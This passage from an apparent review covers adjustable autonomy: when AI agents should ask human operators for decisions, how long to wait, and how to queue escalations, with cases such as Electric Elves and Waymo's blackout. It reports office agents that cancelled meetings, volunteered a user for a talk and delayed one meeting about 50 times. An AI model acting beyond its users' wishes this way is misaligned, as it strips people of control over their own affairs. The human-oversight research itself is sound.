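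An early stop does less harm if another agent can take over. Lu and colleagues let Mistral 24B hand household tasks to a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which used the rest of the same 40-step budget. They report that the success rate improved by over 10%. Llama finished seven tasks that Mistral would have failed alone, and the team lost only two that Mistral would have solved if it had continued. But Llama solved 76% of the tasks when it worked alone from the start, so handing over only the difficult cases is mainly useful when the more capable agent is too expensive or too busy to do everything.

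## Handing a decision to a person and taking it back

An agent that asks a person for a decision may get no answer. The person may be busy, asleep or out of radio range, and the agent usually can't tell which. It can keep waiting or decide by itself, and either choice can harm the rest of the team.

### The Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that went wrong both in handing decisions to people and in taking them back. It was a team of software assistants that the researchers and their colleagues used in their office at the University of Southern California. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which tracked the user through a desktop computer and a handheld device with GPS. The Fridays exchanged messages to coordinate their users' plans.

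Some of these decisions were task allocations. When the group needed a speaker for its research meeting, each Friday could bid for its user, stating whether the user was able and willing to give the talk. An auctioneer agent or the human team leader chose the speaker, and one of them had to decide when to stop waiting for more bids. But Friday most often decided whether its user would reach a meeting on time, and it also ordered lunch, neither of which is task allocation. Each Friday also acted for a different person, so the agents were not interchangeable. The case is therefore evidence about how long agents should wait for people, but it has little bearing on how identical agents can divide work.

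At first, Friday learned from examples. Each example recorded about a dozen facts about a situation, the action the user preferred, and whether the user wanted Friday to make such decisions alone in future. From these, Friday learned one rule for choosing an action and another for choosing whether to act or ask. Whenever it chose to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues sat waiting in the meeting room because the user had not replied and Friday had nothing to tell them.

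The group then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. This helped, but when the system began running around the clock it made some dramatic mistakes:

- Pynadath's Friday reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. It had generalised from a few examples, and it acted on them when the limit expired.
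- Tambe's Friday also cancelled a meeting with the division director, again because it had generalised too far.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The time limit caused only some of these problems. In the first two cases, it forced a decision from an agent that was waiting because it had learned not to make that decision alone. The repeated delays came from a learned rule that the agent followed correctly. Each delay was short, but together they added up to about four hours, and the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. The unwanted talk was the only allocation error.

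### Planning who decides, and for how long

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a whole transfer-of-control strategy in advance. At each step, the agent can give the decision to someone, possibly for a limited time, or change the team's arrangements to make the decision less urgent. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control decides.

In the paper's notation, H gives control to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D changes the arrangements, for example by postponing a meeting. The strategy H(5)A gives the human five minutes to answer, after which the agent decides. With H alone, the agent waits indefinitely for an answer, and with A alone it decides without asking. Friday had started with H and moved to H(5)A. Under a longer strategy such as H(5)DH(10)A, the agent waits five minutes for an answer, postpones the meeting, waits another ten minutes, and then decides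 if the human still hasn't answered.

To compare strategies, the model needs four ingredients:

- **Decision quality.** QH and QA are the expected values of a decision by the human and by the agent. Each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability, so a small chance of a disastrous error can make QA very low.
- **Response probability.** P(t) describes how likely a reply is to arrive at each moment t.
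- **Wait cost.** W(t) is what the team has lost by time t because nobody has decided.
- **Actions that buy time.** Each D has a price, and it moves the wait cost back to what it was some minutes earlier.

A strategy that asks the human and takes control back at time T then has the expected value

U(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (QH − W(t)) dt + Pr(no reply by T) × (QA − W(T))

The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the cases in which the agent has to decide after all.

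### The best time to take control back

A simple case shows what the paper's general model implies for a time limit. The formula and numbers that follow are an illustration based on the model, and Scerri and colleagues do not report them.

Suppose the human is equally likely to reply in any minute, however long the agent has already waited. If replies arrive at a rate r, waiting slightly longer brings a gain of r(QH − QA) per minute, which is the chance of a reply multiplied by the improvement it would bring. The same extra wait costs W′(T), the rate at which the wait cost is rising. The agent should keep waiting while the gain is larger, and take control back when

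W′(T) = r(QH − QA)

Let r be 0.2 per minute, which gives an average reply time of five minutes, the figure Scerri and colleagues report for users at their desks. Let the human's decision be worth 10, the agent's 4, and the wait cost be 0.1t². The left-hand side is then 0.2T and the right-hand side is 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2, so T is 6 minutes. The human has about a 70% chance of answering within that time.

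| Agent takes control back after | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes (never asks) | 4.0 |
| 3 minutes | 6.1 |
| 6 minutes | 6.5 |
| 10 minutes | 6.2 |
| 20 minutes | 5.3 |
| Never | 5.0 |

Setting the limit a minute or two off makes little difference here, and the five-minute limit that caused trouble in the office would have been almost perfect. But a five-minute limit does much worse if the user is away or if a mistake by the agent would be very serious. Users whom Friday contacted through the handheld device took an hour to reply on average.

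| Situation | Best limit | Value with best limit | Value with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at desk, ordinary decision (gap of 6) | 6 minutes | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| User away, ordinary decision (gap of 6) | 30 seconds | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| User at desk, agent's mistakes expensive (gap of 30) | 30 minutes | 5.0 | −2.4 |

Cancelling the weekly research meeting belongs in the last row. No single time limit suits all three rows, though five minutes was reasonable in itself.

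The result also depends on how the wait cost grows. If it rises at a constant rate, W′ is the same at every moment, so the balance never changes during the wait and the best limit is either none or zero. With the first row's numbers, the agent should ask and never take control back if the cost is 1 per minute, which is below 1.2, but should not ask at all if it is 1.5 per minute, which is above 1.2. A limit somewhere in between makes sense only when each extra minute of delay is worse than the last, as when a roomful of people is waiting. If the cost instead rises more slowly over time, the equation can give the worst moment to take over, because the agent has already waited through the minutes that add most to the cost and gives up just as further waiting would add little.

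When identical agents stop waiting at the same moment, the A at the end of the strategy has to stand for a fallback that breaks the tie between them, such as a fixed priority.

### Three lemmas

Scerri and colleagues prove three general results about which strategies are worth considering. The first gives the condition for ending a strategy with the agent in control. Let τ be the moment when the reply will arrive if it has not come by time t, and let E stand for the average over all the values τ could take. Taking control back beats leaving it with the human for ever if, at some time t before the deadline,

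E[W(τ)] − W(t) > QH − QA

The left-hand side is the team's expected further wait cost, and the right-hand side is the benefit of the better decision. In the first example above, the expected further cost at minute t is t + 5, which exceeds the gap of 6 after the first minute. Any limit longer than one minute is therefore better than none, although the best limit is six minutes. The lemma can be used to decide whether the agent should ever take control back, but the timing requires a separate calculation.

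The second lemma concerns buying time. Adding a D is worthwhile if it saves more in expected wait cost than it costs:

E[W(τ) without D] − E[W(τ) with D] > price of D

In the version of the model that Scerri and colleagues plot, where wait costs rise exponentially, D is most valuable when the chance of a reply is intermediate. The extra time doesn't help if the user almost certainly won't reply or is about to reply anyway.

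In the running example, suppose six minutes have passed without a reply. Friday could decide alone, which is worth 4. It could also postpone the meeting by six minutes, which returns the wait cost to its slow early growth, and ask for another six minutes, which is worth 6.5. Postponing is better if its penalty is less than 2.5. But if the user still hasn't replied six minutes later, Friday would postpone again by the same calculation, and would keep doing so as long as the penalty stayed the same. An agent that calculated like this could delay a meeting 50 times. The final version of Friday avoided this because each further delay of a meeting carried a larger penalty than the last, and the planner ruled out a fourth.

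According to the third lemma, no fixed number of delays is best for every problem. For any number K, a strategy with exactly K delays is best under some combination of reply times, decision qualities and wait costs.

### Seven months of use

The group replaced the learned rules with a *Markov decision process*, a planning model that lists the possible states, the probability of moving from one to another, and the reward for each action. A standard algorithm calculates the best action in every state. The model had 2,800 states for each meeting, and each state included the user's location, the time left and any earlier delays.

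Scerri and colleagues also calculated the expected value of several simple strategies for typical meetings. Under H, the person has no time limit, while under HA and HDA the agent takes control back at the best moment.

| Meeting and user's location | A | H | HA | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
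| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses under H come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only their sign means much. In the other columns, asking roughly doubles or triples the value when the user is in the office, but adds nothing when the user is away and people are waiting at a large meeting.

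Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of these changes without asking. Seven auctions chose speakers for the research meeting. The auctioneer agent closed five by itself, and a person decided the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Not everyone had to bid, and one auction closed with four bids.

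The planner turned out to be unnecessary for the auctions. The meetings were alike and bids arrived in a fairly regular pattern, so the best strategy hardly changed from one auction to the next. Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner with three lines of code for the HA strategy and replayed the logs of three auctions. The planner had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the short program would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% left. A well-chosen time limit may be enough for an allocation that recurs under steady conditions.

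After the change, the agents never repeated the four kinds of mistake described earlier, and Scerri and colleagues report that the remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too soon. The group also sent very few emails to announce delays. But there was no control group, and nobody measured how much time the assistants saved. Several of the users had designed the system, including all three of the paper's authors. Users also adapted to the agents, some by arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. In the retrospective *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) write that they had designed the project to study coordination among software agents and had not anticipated the problem of when agents should act alone.

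The planner also assumed that users' replies were correct. If a user asked for a 15-minute delay, it planned for the user to arrive 15 minutes later. This assumption makes QH too high whenever people misjudge the situation. If the true gap in the first example were 2 instead of 6, the best limit would fall from six minutes to two, and if the agent's decisions were better than the human's, the agent shouldn't ask at all. An agent's decisions can be better when the operator has an overview but lacks the details that each agent has. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) cites earlier disaster-response simulations in which human advice sometimes made the team perform worse, and concludes that agents can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject it.

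### When agents stop asking

Scerri and colleagues tested whether an agent asks the user more often as mistakes become more serious. They varied the penalties in the meeting planner and counted the states in which its policy was to ask. As the penalties increased, the count rose at first and then fell, so the agent asked most when they were moderate.

Friday decided alone at both low and high values of two different costs. The first was the cost of changing a meeting. When it was low, errors did little harm. When it was very high, Friday could be confident that it should leave the meeting as it was. It was unsure enough to need the user only between these extremes. The second was the cost of keeping colleagues waiting. When it was low, a wrong guess about the user's arrival wasted little of value. When it was high, Friday couldn't risk a slow reply, so it decided alone even though its decisions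 in these states were poor.

A supervisor who receives few questions therefore can't conclude that the agents are confident, because they may have judged that there is no time to ask. However, the experiment counted states in a calculated policy and weighted rare and common states equally, so it doesn't show how often real users would have received questions.

Scerri and colleagues then moved from the office to randomly generated problems, each with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. The best strategy included more than one transfer of control in 70% of them. When wait costs grew slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable decision-maker and leave it there. When they grew fast, it was usually to ask briefly and then take control back. Longer strategies were mostly useful at growth rates in between. All the problems had exponentially rising wait costs and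 an agent that could decide instantly but less well than anyone else, conditions that favor taking control back.

Scerri and colleagues also compared the model with a 2001 experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, which measured how remotely controlled robots performed as their operator paid less and less attention. Performance fell less for the more independent robots. Scerri and colleagues reproduced the general shape of these results by describing each control system as a strategy. But they chose the decision qualities to suit the systems after the results were known, so the match supports the model less than a prediction made in advance would.

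### Limits that users set themselves

Users sometimes knew better than the planner when they wanted to decide, so Scerri and colleagues let them add constraints that forbid or require particular actions or states. Some users forbade their Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. If a user was in the office at the time of a meeting, a constraint could also forbid Friday to do anything except ask the user.

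The planner works backwards from each constraint. If a state is forbidden, the planner also rules out every action that might lead to it, even with a small probability. A state with no permitted actions left becomes forbidden too. When constraints conflict, the planner obeys prohibitions first and requirements second, and it uses expected value only to choose among the remaining options. Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy satisfies all the constraints whenever this is possible. The guarantee applies only to events in the model, so it would not cover a wrong location reading from the handheld device.

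Merging all the users' constraints produced ten distinct ones, more than any single user had supplied. They eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. They also shortened planning time by 28%, and by 53% in the largest version of the problem. Even with all ten, the planner still had a wide choice of strategies.

A constraint can also bring back the original fault. If a user requires Friday to ask in a certain state and then doesn't answer, Friday can't take back control while that state lasts. Such a requirement makes sense if the user is sure to reply, so it suited people sitting at their desks.

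### Learning when to switch control

The meeting planner needed estimates of how well and how quickly people decide. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, designed an algorithm that learns part of this from experience. At each step, either the machine or the human is in control, and the algorithm tries to minimise the sum of three costs:

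total cost = cost of what happens + cost of using the human + cost of switching

The last term penalizes switches because each one requires attention from the person. Without it, two plans with the same amount of human control would look equally good, even if one passed control back and forth at every step. The term serves the same purpose as the switching penalties that keep drones from turning round.

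The algorithm begins without knowing how the human or the machine behaves. It keeps a range of plausible estimates for each and acts as if the most favourable ones were true, which leads it to try options it knows little about. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that its *regret*, the total amount by which it does worse than the best possible switching rule, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The average regret per step therefore roughly halves each time the number of steps quadruples.

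The algorithm was tested in a simple three-lane driving simulation, with penalties of 2 for grass, 4 for stones and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on empty roads and drove almost perfectly there, while the simulated human was better in heavy traffic. The algorithm learned to leave the machine in control on quiet roads and switch to the human when traffic increased. With a single human-machine team, it did about as well as a standard learning algorithm. With ten teams that had different human drivers but similar roads, it did much better than the standard algorithm because it shared what it learned about the roads across teams.

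This is promising for fleets, whose agents also share an environment. But the human in these tests was simulated by a formula that chose the lane with the lowest estimated cost after adding some noise. It was always available, took control instantly and drove equally well after every switch. Real people do none of this reliably, and delayed replies were the problem in the office. The single-team test also ran for 20,000 episodes of ten steps, so a real person would have had to be available for 200,000 decisions.

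### More automation as a deadline approaches

A person and an automated system can share control of a decision. In *ALARMS*, Carlin, Schurr and Marecki (2012) planned how a cockpit system should divide the handling of hazards between the pilot and the automation. Their model has several levels of automation. At a low level the pilot handles the hazard, and at a high level the system does. The pilot takes longer but earns a higher reward. No reward is available after a deadline, set at 20 seconds in their examples.

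With one mild weather hazard, the best plan was to leave it to the pilot while more than five seconds remained, and to use more automation after that. With a more serious weather hazard and a mild deviation from the planned altitude, the plan assigned both to the pilot at first, then gave the altitude deviation to the automation when there was no longer enough time for both. When Carlin and colleagues increased the reward for correcting the altitude, the plan gave the weather to the automation instead. During landing, when the modeled pilot was slower, the shift toward automation came earlier.

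This is itself a task allocation, and it has an advantage over H(5)A. A pilot who runs short of time loses only the less important hazard, whereas an agent that takes back a single decision removes the person completely. But no pilots took part, and the results follow from the assumptions that pilots are better and slower. Calculating a plan for two hazards took 40.5 seconds, twice the time available, so the system would have to look up plans prepared before the flight.

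### Asking without stopping work

The language-model agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) counts a sub-task as failed when it exceeds a maximum number of steps, and asks a person for help after more than three failures in a row. A lower threshold would bring help sooner but interrupt the person more often. The decision to ask is based on the agent's lack of progress, not on how long the person will take to reply or how much harm the wait will do.

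*AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for running large groups of agents, prevents circular waits by checking, before an agent starts to wait, that the agent it is asking can answer without first needing the asker's results. If the waiting time runs out, the question stays open. The agent can continue with the gap on record, or its superior can seek clarification, give the work to another agent or drop the requirement. The system never treats a missing result as an accepted one. Pynadath's Friday had none of these options when it ran out of time, and had to choose an action as if it knew enough.

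An agent can also lose less time by waiting if it does other work while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) builds on the earlier work on transfers of control with a model in which an agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. The agent can search old records, ask the buyer or work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

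Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because the information may not be in the records at all. If p is the probability that it is there, and α is the chance that one search finds it if so, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second, 14% on the third and 8% on the fourth, so asking eventually becomes better than searching again.

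Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking for help before it is stuck. Suppose the user from the first example is at a desk, but the agent has ten minutes of other work. The team loses nothing by waiting during those ten minutes, so under the formula for the best limit, the best time to take control back moves from 6 minutes to 16. The chance that the user has not replied by then falls from 30% to 4%. The agent gets a human decision almost every time without any extra idle time, provided that it asks at the start of the ten minutes and not at the end. This advantage shrinks if many agents do the same, because early questions that the agents could have answered themselves then take up one person's attention.

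## Which cases to escalate when operators are few

When one operator supervises many agents, a question from one agent can delay the operator's answer to another agent. Agents should therefore settle what they can among themselves, and some of their disagreements need no human judgement.

### Ties and real conflicts

When the two identical drones have two sites to search, it doesn't matter to the missing hiker which drone searches which site. A fixed rule based on the drones' numbers assigns the sites as well as any expert could.

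With a third site to the north, the drones have six ways to search two different sites. These plans form three pairs, one for each site left unsearched. The two plans in a pair differ only in which drone goes where, so the fixed rule still works within a pair. But choosing between pairs is a real conflict that calls for judgement, because it decides which site waits. Suppose the hiker's phone last connected from the east, an elderly couple is overdue in the west, and a school group is late in the north but probably just slow. Someone has to weigh a small risk to many children against a larger risk to one or two adults.

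The policy's scores may not show the difference. If the designer valued every site at 10, all six plans score 20. A system that asks the operator whenever its two best plans score about the same will ask which drone should fly east as well as which site should wait. A better test is to compare what the plans leave undone. If both serve the same people equally well, a rule can choose between them.

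The operator could settle some real conflicts before launch by ranking the kinds of site, for example by putting confirmed sightings ahead of late arrivals. The drones would apply the ranking themselves and ask only about cases it doesn't cover.

### When an agent should ask

Designers have used several triggers for a request, and each makes a different kind of mistake.

| Trigger | The agent asks when | Typical mistake |
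|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | It is unsure of its choice | Asks about harmless ties, but not when it is confidently wrong |
| Expected benefit | A person's answer should help by more than asking costs | Relies on estimates of the person's accuracy and the cost of errors |
| Missing progress | Nothing has improved for a set time | Asks late, and never if the team works steadily on the wrong task |
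| Severity of error | A mistake would do serious harm | Asks about dangerous decisions that are easy to get right |

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Fleet-DAgger* that low confidence can be a poor sign that a robot needs help. Their robot arms pushed a block to a target and learned from people's corrections. Several pushes were often equally good, and people picked one arbitrarily. Hoque and colleagues point out that a robot can be very uncertain which push to choose without needing help, just as a drone can be uncertain which of two equivalent plans to follow.

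Low confidence works better as a reason to escalate when only one answer is right. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) tested it on 500 hard mathematics questions with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Answers with longer working were more likely to be wrong, so the system sent the questions with the longest working to a human expert. Sending away 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3 235B's error rate from about 3% to under 1% on the rest. In round numbers, the expert would get 38 questions, including about 10 of the model's 14 errors. The method also helped DeepSeek R1 but not OpenAI's o3, so a sign of low confidence that works for one model may not work for another.

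Reasoning models are also slow. Qwen3 took about two minutes per question, so Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of it. Llama could answer a question, pass it to Qwen3 or send it straight to the expert. When Llama handled 60% of the questions, the average time fell by 38%. The saving would have been about 50% if those questions had been typical, but Llama handled the easy ones, and the rest took Qwen3 longer than average. Average accuracy on the questions the models answered themselves fell from 99% to 93%.

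This study used an imaginary expert who answered every question instantly and correctly. Real experts are slower, and their accuracy matters on the hardest questions, since those are the ones they receive.

An expected-benefit trigger takes the expert's accuracy into account. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives one for a small language model that can hand its work to a larger one. The helper is another model rather than a person, but the formula applies to either. Suppose the agent has a probability b of being right, the helper has a probability q, a mistake costs L and asking costs γ. If we leave out the work that the agent saves by stopping early, it should ask when

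(q − b) × L > γ

The formula combines the agent's confidence with the severity of a mistake, L. With the values in Shaikh's simulation (q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1), the agent should ask if its chance of being right is below 75%. If a mistake is ten times as severe, it should ask below 88.5%. In a tie without stakes, L is zero, so the agent should never ask, however uncertain it is.

Shaikh tried the method on 257 programming tasks with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The small model solved 62% of the tasks alone and the large one 81%. While the small model wrote, a separate program estimated its chance of success and handed the task to the large model if the estimate fell too low. It handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 75%. Together the two models generated slightly less text than the small model would have alone, because the small model abandoned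 so many failing attempts. Deciding only after the small model had finished required about 40% more text for the same success rate. The experiment was one run with one pair of models, and it used a constant threshold instead of the more elaborate rule Shaikh derives.

The method depends on the estimate of b. In a simulation, Shaikh made some of the wrong answers look exactly like right ones. As the share of wrong answers disguised this way rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the agent's requests for help fell from 47% of cases to 37%. Fewer requests can therefore mean that agents are making more mistakes without noticing.

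### Asking for help with the division of work

Most of these triggers concern one agent's own task, but *HARP* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lets a whole team ask for help with dividing its work. Its agents fought battles in the computer game StarCraft II and learned during training to split into groups. During play, the system measured how much the estimated returns differed within and between groups. When this variance exceeded its highest recent value, the team asked a person to propose new groups. A neural network then estimated whether the proposal was better than the current grouping, so a non-expert could get feedback and try again.

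Human help improved results most on a map where five marines face six. On its own, the learned policy put all five in one group and won 65.6% of its battles. It won all of them with human help. Hu and colleagues report that people often split the marines up, moving the healthier ones forward and the weaker ones back. The team of agents requested help in about 20% of steps on this map, but in under 3% on an easier one.

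This is close to the problem of the identical drones, since the marines have equal abilities and differ only in their current state. But the person also supplied actions for the agents, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from regrouping. The trigger compares the team only with its own recent past, so a team that has divided its work badly in the same way from the start may never set it off.

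### One operator, many agents

Suppose one operator takes a minute per case on average, and each agent asks once an hour on average. Requests come at random moments, and the time per case also varies randomly. The agents do other work while they wait, so a long queue doesn't slow the flow of new requests. With N agents, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from request to resolution:

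T = 60 / (60 − N) minutes

| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1.5 minutes |
| 40 | 67% | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 30 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% | No limit, as the queue keeps growing |

Going from 40 agents to 55 increases the operator's work by 38% but quadruples the average time to resolve a case, including the wait for the operator. With 55 agents, the operator still has free time, but only when no agent needs help, and it can't be saved for busy periods. Some of the delay comes from variation in how long the operator spends on each case. If every case took the operator exactly a minute, the average time to resolve one with 55 agents, including the wait, would be 6.5 minutes.

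If a fifth of the requests from the 55 agents are ties with nothing at stake, settling them by rule leaves 44 requests an hour. By the same formula, the average time then falls from 12 minutes to less than 4.

Having few operators also changes how long an agent should wait for a reply, because the reply time depends on how many other agents are asking. An agent that sets its time limit when few others are asking will take back control too early when demand rises.

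### Requests that arrive together

The formula assumes that agents request help independently of one another. Agents that share a policy often break this assumption. If fog reaches the search area, every drone's camera gives a similar blurred picture, the shared network produces similarly low confidence for each, and all the drones ask for help at about the same time.

If all 55 agents ask at once, the operator finishes the first case after about a minute and the last after about 55, so the average is 28 minutes. That is more than twice the 12 minutes in the table, although the operator receives the same number of requests in the hour.

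Adding operators helps much more when requests arrive at random than when they arrive all at once. If ten operators share one queue from 550 agents, each has as much work as before, but the average time to resolution drops from 12 minutes to under 2, because one operator is often free when another is busy. If all 550 agents ask at once, the average is still about 28 minutes. A company could see excellent response times for months and still be unprepared for the first event that affects its whole fleet.

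This happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overcrowded streets. In a filing with the California regulator, Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

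Waymo wrote that it had introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The checks had worked during smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025).

The delays also affected people outside the queue. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cited three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. At a city hearing described by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised and said the surge had also delayed answers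 on its hotline for first responders. Routine requests can therefore delay urgent ones unless separate staff handle the urgent ones.

This case shows how one event can make many copies of a policy request help at once. It involved fleet supervision rather than task allocation, because each car needed an answer about its own intersection and the cars weren't deciding which of them should do which job. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This reduces the number of requests but also removes some human checks, and Waymo's post doesn't include how often those checks had changed what a car did.

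Another remedy would be to group requests that have the same cause. If 55 drones send requests about whether to continue in fog, the operator could answer once for all of them. That would take about one minute instead of 55, but a wrong answer would affect all of those drones.

### Rationing the operator's time

An agent can look at the queue before it joins. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (Raeissi and Farinelli, 2018) simulated five boats that monitored water quality and shared one operator. A boat with a problem could ask for help or try to carry on alone. Carrying on failed 90% of the time when the battery was low, 40% when the boat was in a dangerous area and 20% when it was about to lose its connection. After a failure, the operator had to spend extra time on the boat.

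Each boat learned by trial and error when to ask for help. Boats that could see the length of the queue spent 40% less time waiting than those that couldn't. Total idle time was up to 68% lower than in a system where every boat always asked and the operator helped them in order of arrival.

The operator in this simulation was nearly overloaded, with problems arising at 93% of the rate at which the operator could solve them. That is close to the 92% with 55 agents in the table above, and at that level skipping a few requests greatly reduces waiting. Failures also only delayed the boats, so the policy would need much larger penalties if a failed boat could sink or injure someone. Raeissi and Farinelli also assumed that two boats would almost never need help at the same moment, so the result doesn't cover events like the power cut.

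*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a language model that answers questions should send one to a human expert. The best policy does so only if the model's chance of being right is below a threshold, which falls as more questions wait for the expert. In the experiments, the penalties were 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round.

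The table gives this threshold for the last round of a run, when their formula is simplest. The last column applies the same formula to mistakes that are ten times as serious.

| Questions already waiting | Ask if accuracy is below (mistake costs 1) | Ask if accuracy is below (mistake costs 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 97% |
| 4 | 35% | 94% |
| 7 | 9% | 91% |

With seven questions waiting, the policy with the lowest total penalty lets the model give an answer that is wrong nine times out of ten. That may be acceptable for trivial questions. When mistakes are serious, the escalation threshold hardly changes as the queue grows. A system that handles both kinds of question therefore needs a separate error penalty for each, or it will also let dangerous mistakes through when the queue is long.

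The agents also have to learn how accurate they are at each level of confidence, and they learn this only from the cases the expert reviews. If the model seems reliable too early, the agents stop escalating cases and the expert never finds the model's mistakes. The algorithm by Saketos and colleagues avoids this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy until it has enough reviews. In one test, a small Qwen3 model answered each medical question 20 times. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. On these questions, a policy that treated the level of agreement as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method.

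In this model, a busy expert is slower but always right. By contrast, *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) studies people who make more mistakes when they have more to do. Participants had two minutes to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, using written rules. Anyone who followed the rules correctly would identify 87% of the hostile objects and wrongly flag about 5% of the others.

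Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model roughly matched the participants' results. In the model, a person takes 12 seconds per object and so finishes ten in two minutes, and the system labels the rest at random. With 15 objects, the share of hostile objects identified then falls to about 75%, and the false alarm rate rises to 20%. The study's automated classifier achieved 81% and 18%, so it would do better alone than with an operator who had 15 objects to judge, but an operator with ten or fewer would do better than the classifier.

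For each object, their method compares the expected cost of the machine's decision with that of the person's decision at a given workload. It refers the objects for which the person's decision would lower the expected cost most, and repeats the calculation for other workloads to find the best number to refer. In a second experiment, 14 participants worked with this method and with a simpler one that always referred seven objects out of 30, regardless of which ones the machine was unsure about. The first method had a lower average cost, and the difference was statistically significant.

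The estimates of human accuracy may be too high because Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the assigned objects, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. Those were probably the people who coped worst with the workload, and a real control room would still have to plan for them.

### Whom to help first

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots that ran the same policy and shared ten supervisors. When several robots were waiting for help, the method first chose those that could not continue without a reset, then those that were most uncertain, and then those at the greatest risk of getting stuck. A supervisor had to stay with a robot for at least five steps, which prevented rapid switching.

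At the start of each run, the method left stuck robots idle by design. The policy was still poor, so the supervisors' time was better spent demonstrating the task than resetting robots that would soon fail again. Identical agents tend to need help at the same time, but they can also all learn from one human response, and here every demonstration improved the policy for all 100 robots.

Hoque and colleagues' method earned the fleet up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human time as the alternatives. The supervisors in this test were trained programs that switched instantly between robots and always understood the situation. With four real robot arms and two people, the method still did best, but only by a small margin. The robots also worked independently on separate copies of a task, so none could take over another's work.

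### Which operator to ask

When there are several operators, the system also has to decide who gets each case. Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* with ten pairs of participants. One member of each pair was near a nursing robot and wore an augmented-reality headset, while the other supervised it remotely on a screen. The robot collected medicines from shelves, and the researchers staged failures such as a hidden package, a failed grasp or an object too large for the gripper. Both participants were solving small Sudoku puzzles and had to stop whenever the robot requested help.

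Genua and colleagues compared an adaptive method with assigning each failure to one of two people at random. The adaptive method estimated each person's physical ability, mental ability and responsiveness from 20 minutes of earlier failures. It then assigned each new failure according to these estimates, the failure's urgency and how much time each person had already spent helping.

| Measure | Random choice | Adaptive choice |
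|---|---|---|
| Failures the team resolved within the time threshold | 69% | 85% |
| Same, remote operator | 40.5% | 55% |
| Same, local operator | 99.2% | 100% |
| Time to complete the whole task | 633 seconds | 572 seconds |
| Total duration of failures | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Difference between the two operators' recovery times | 132 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Sudoku puzzles solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

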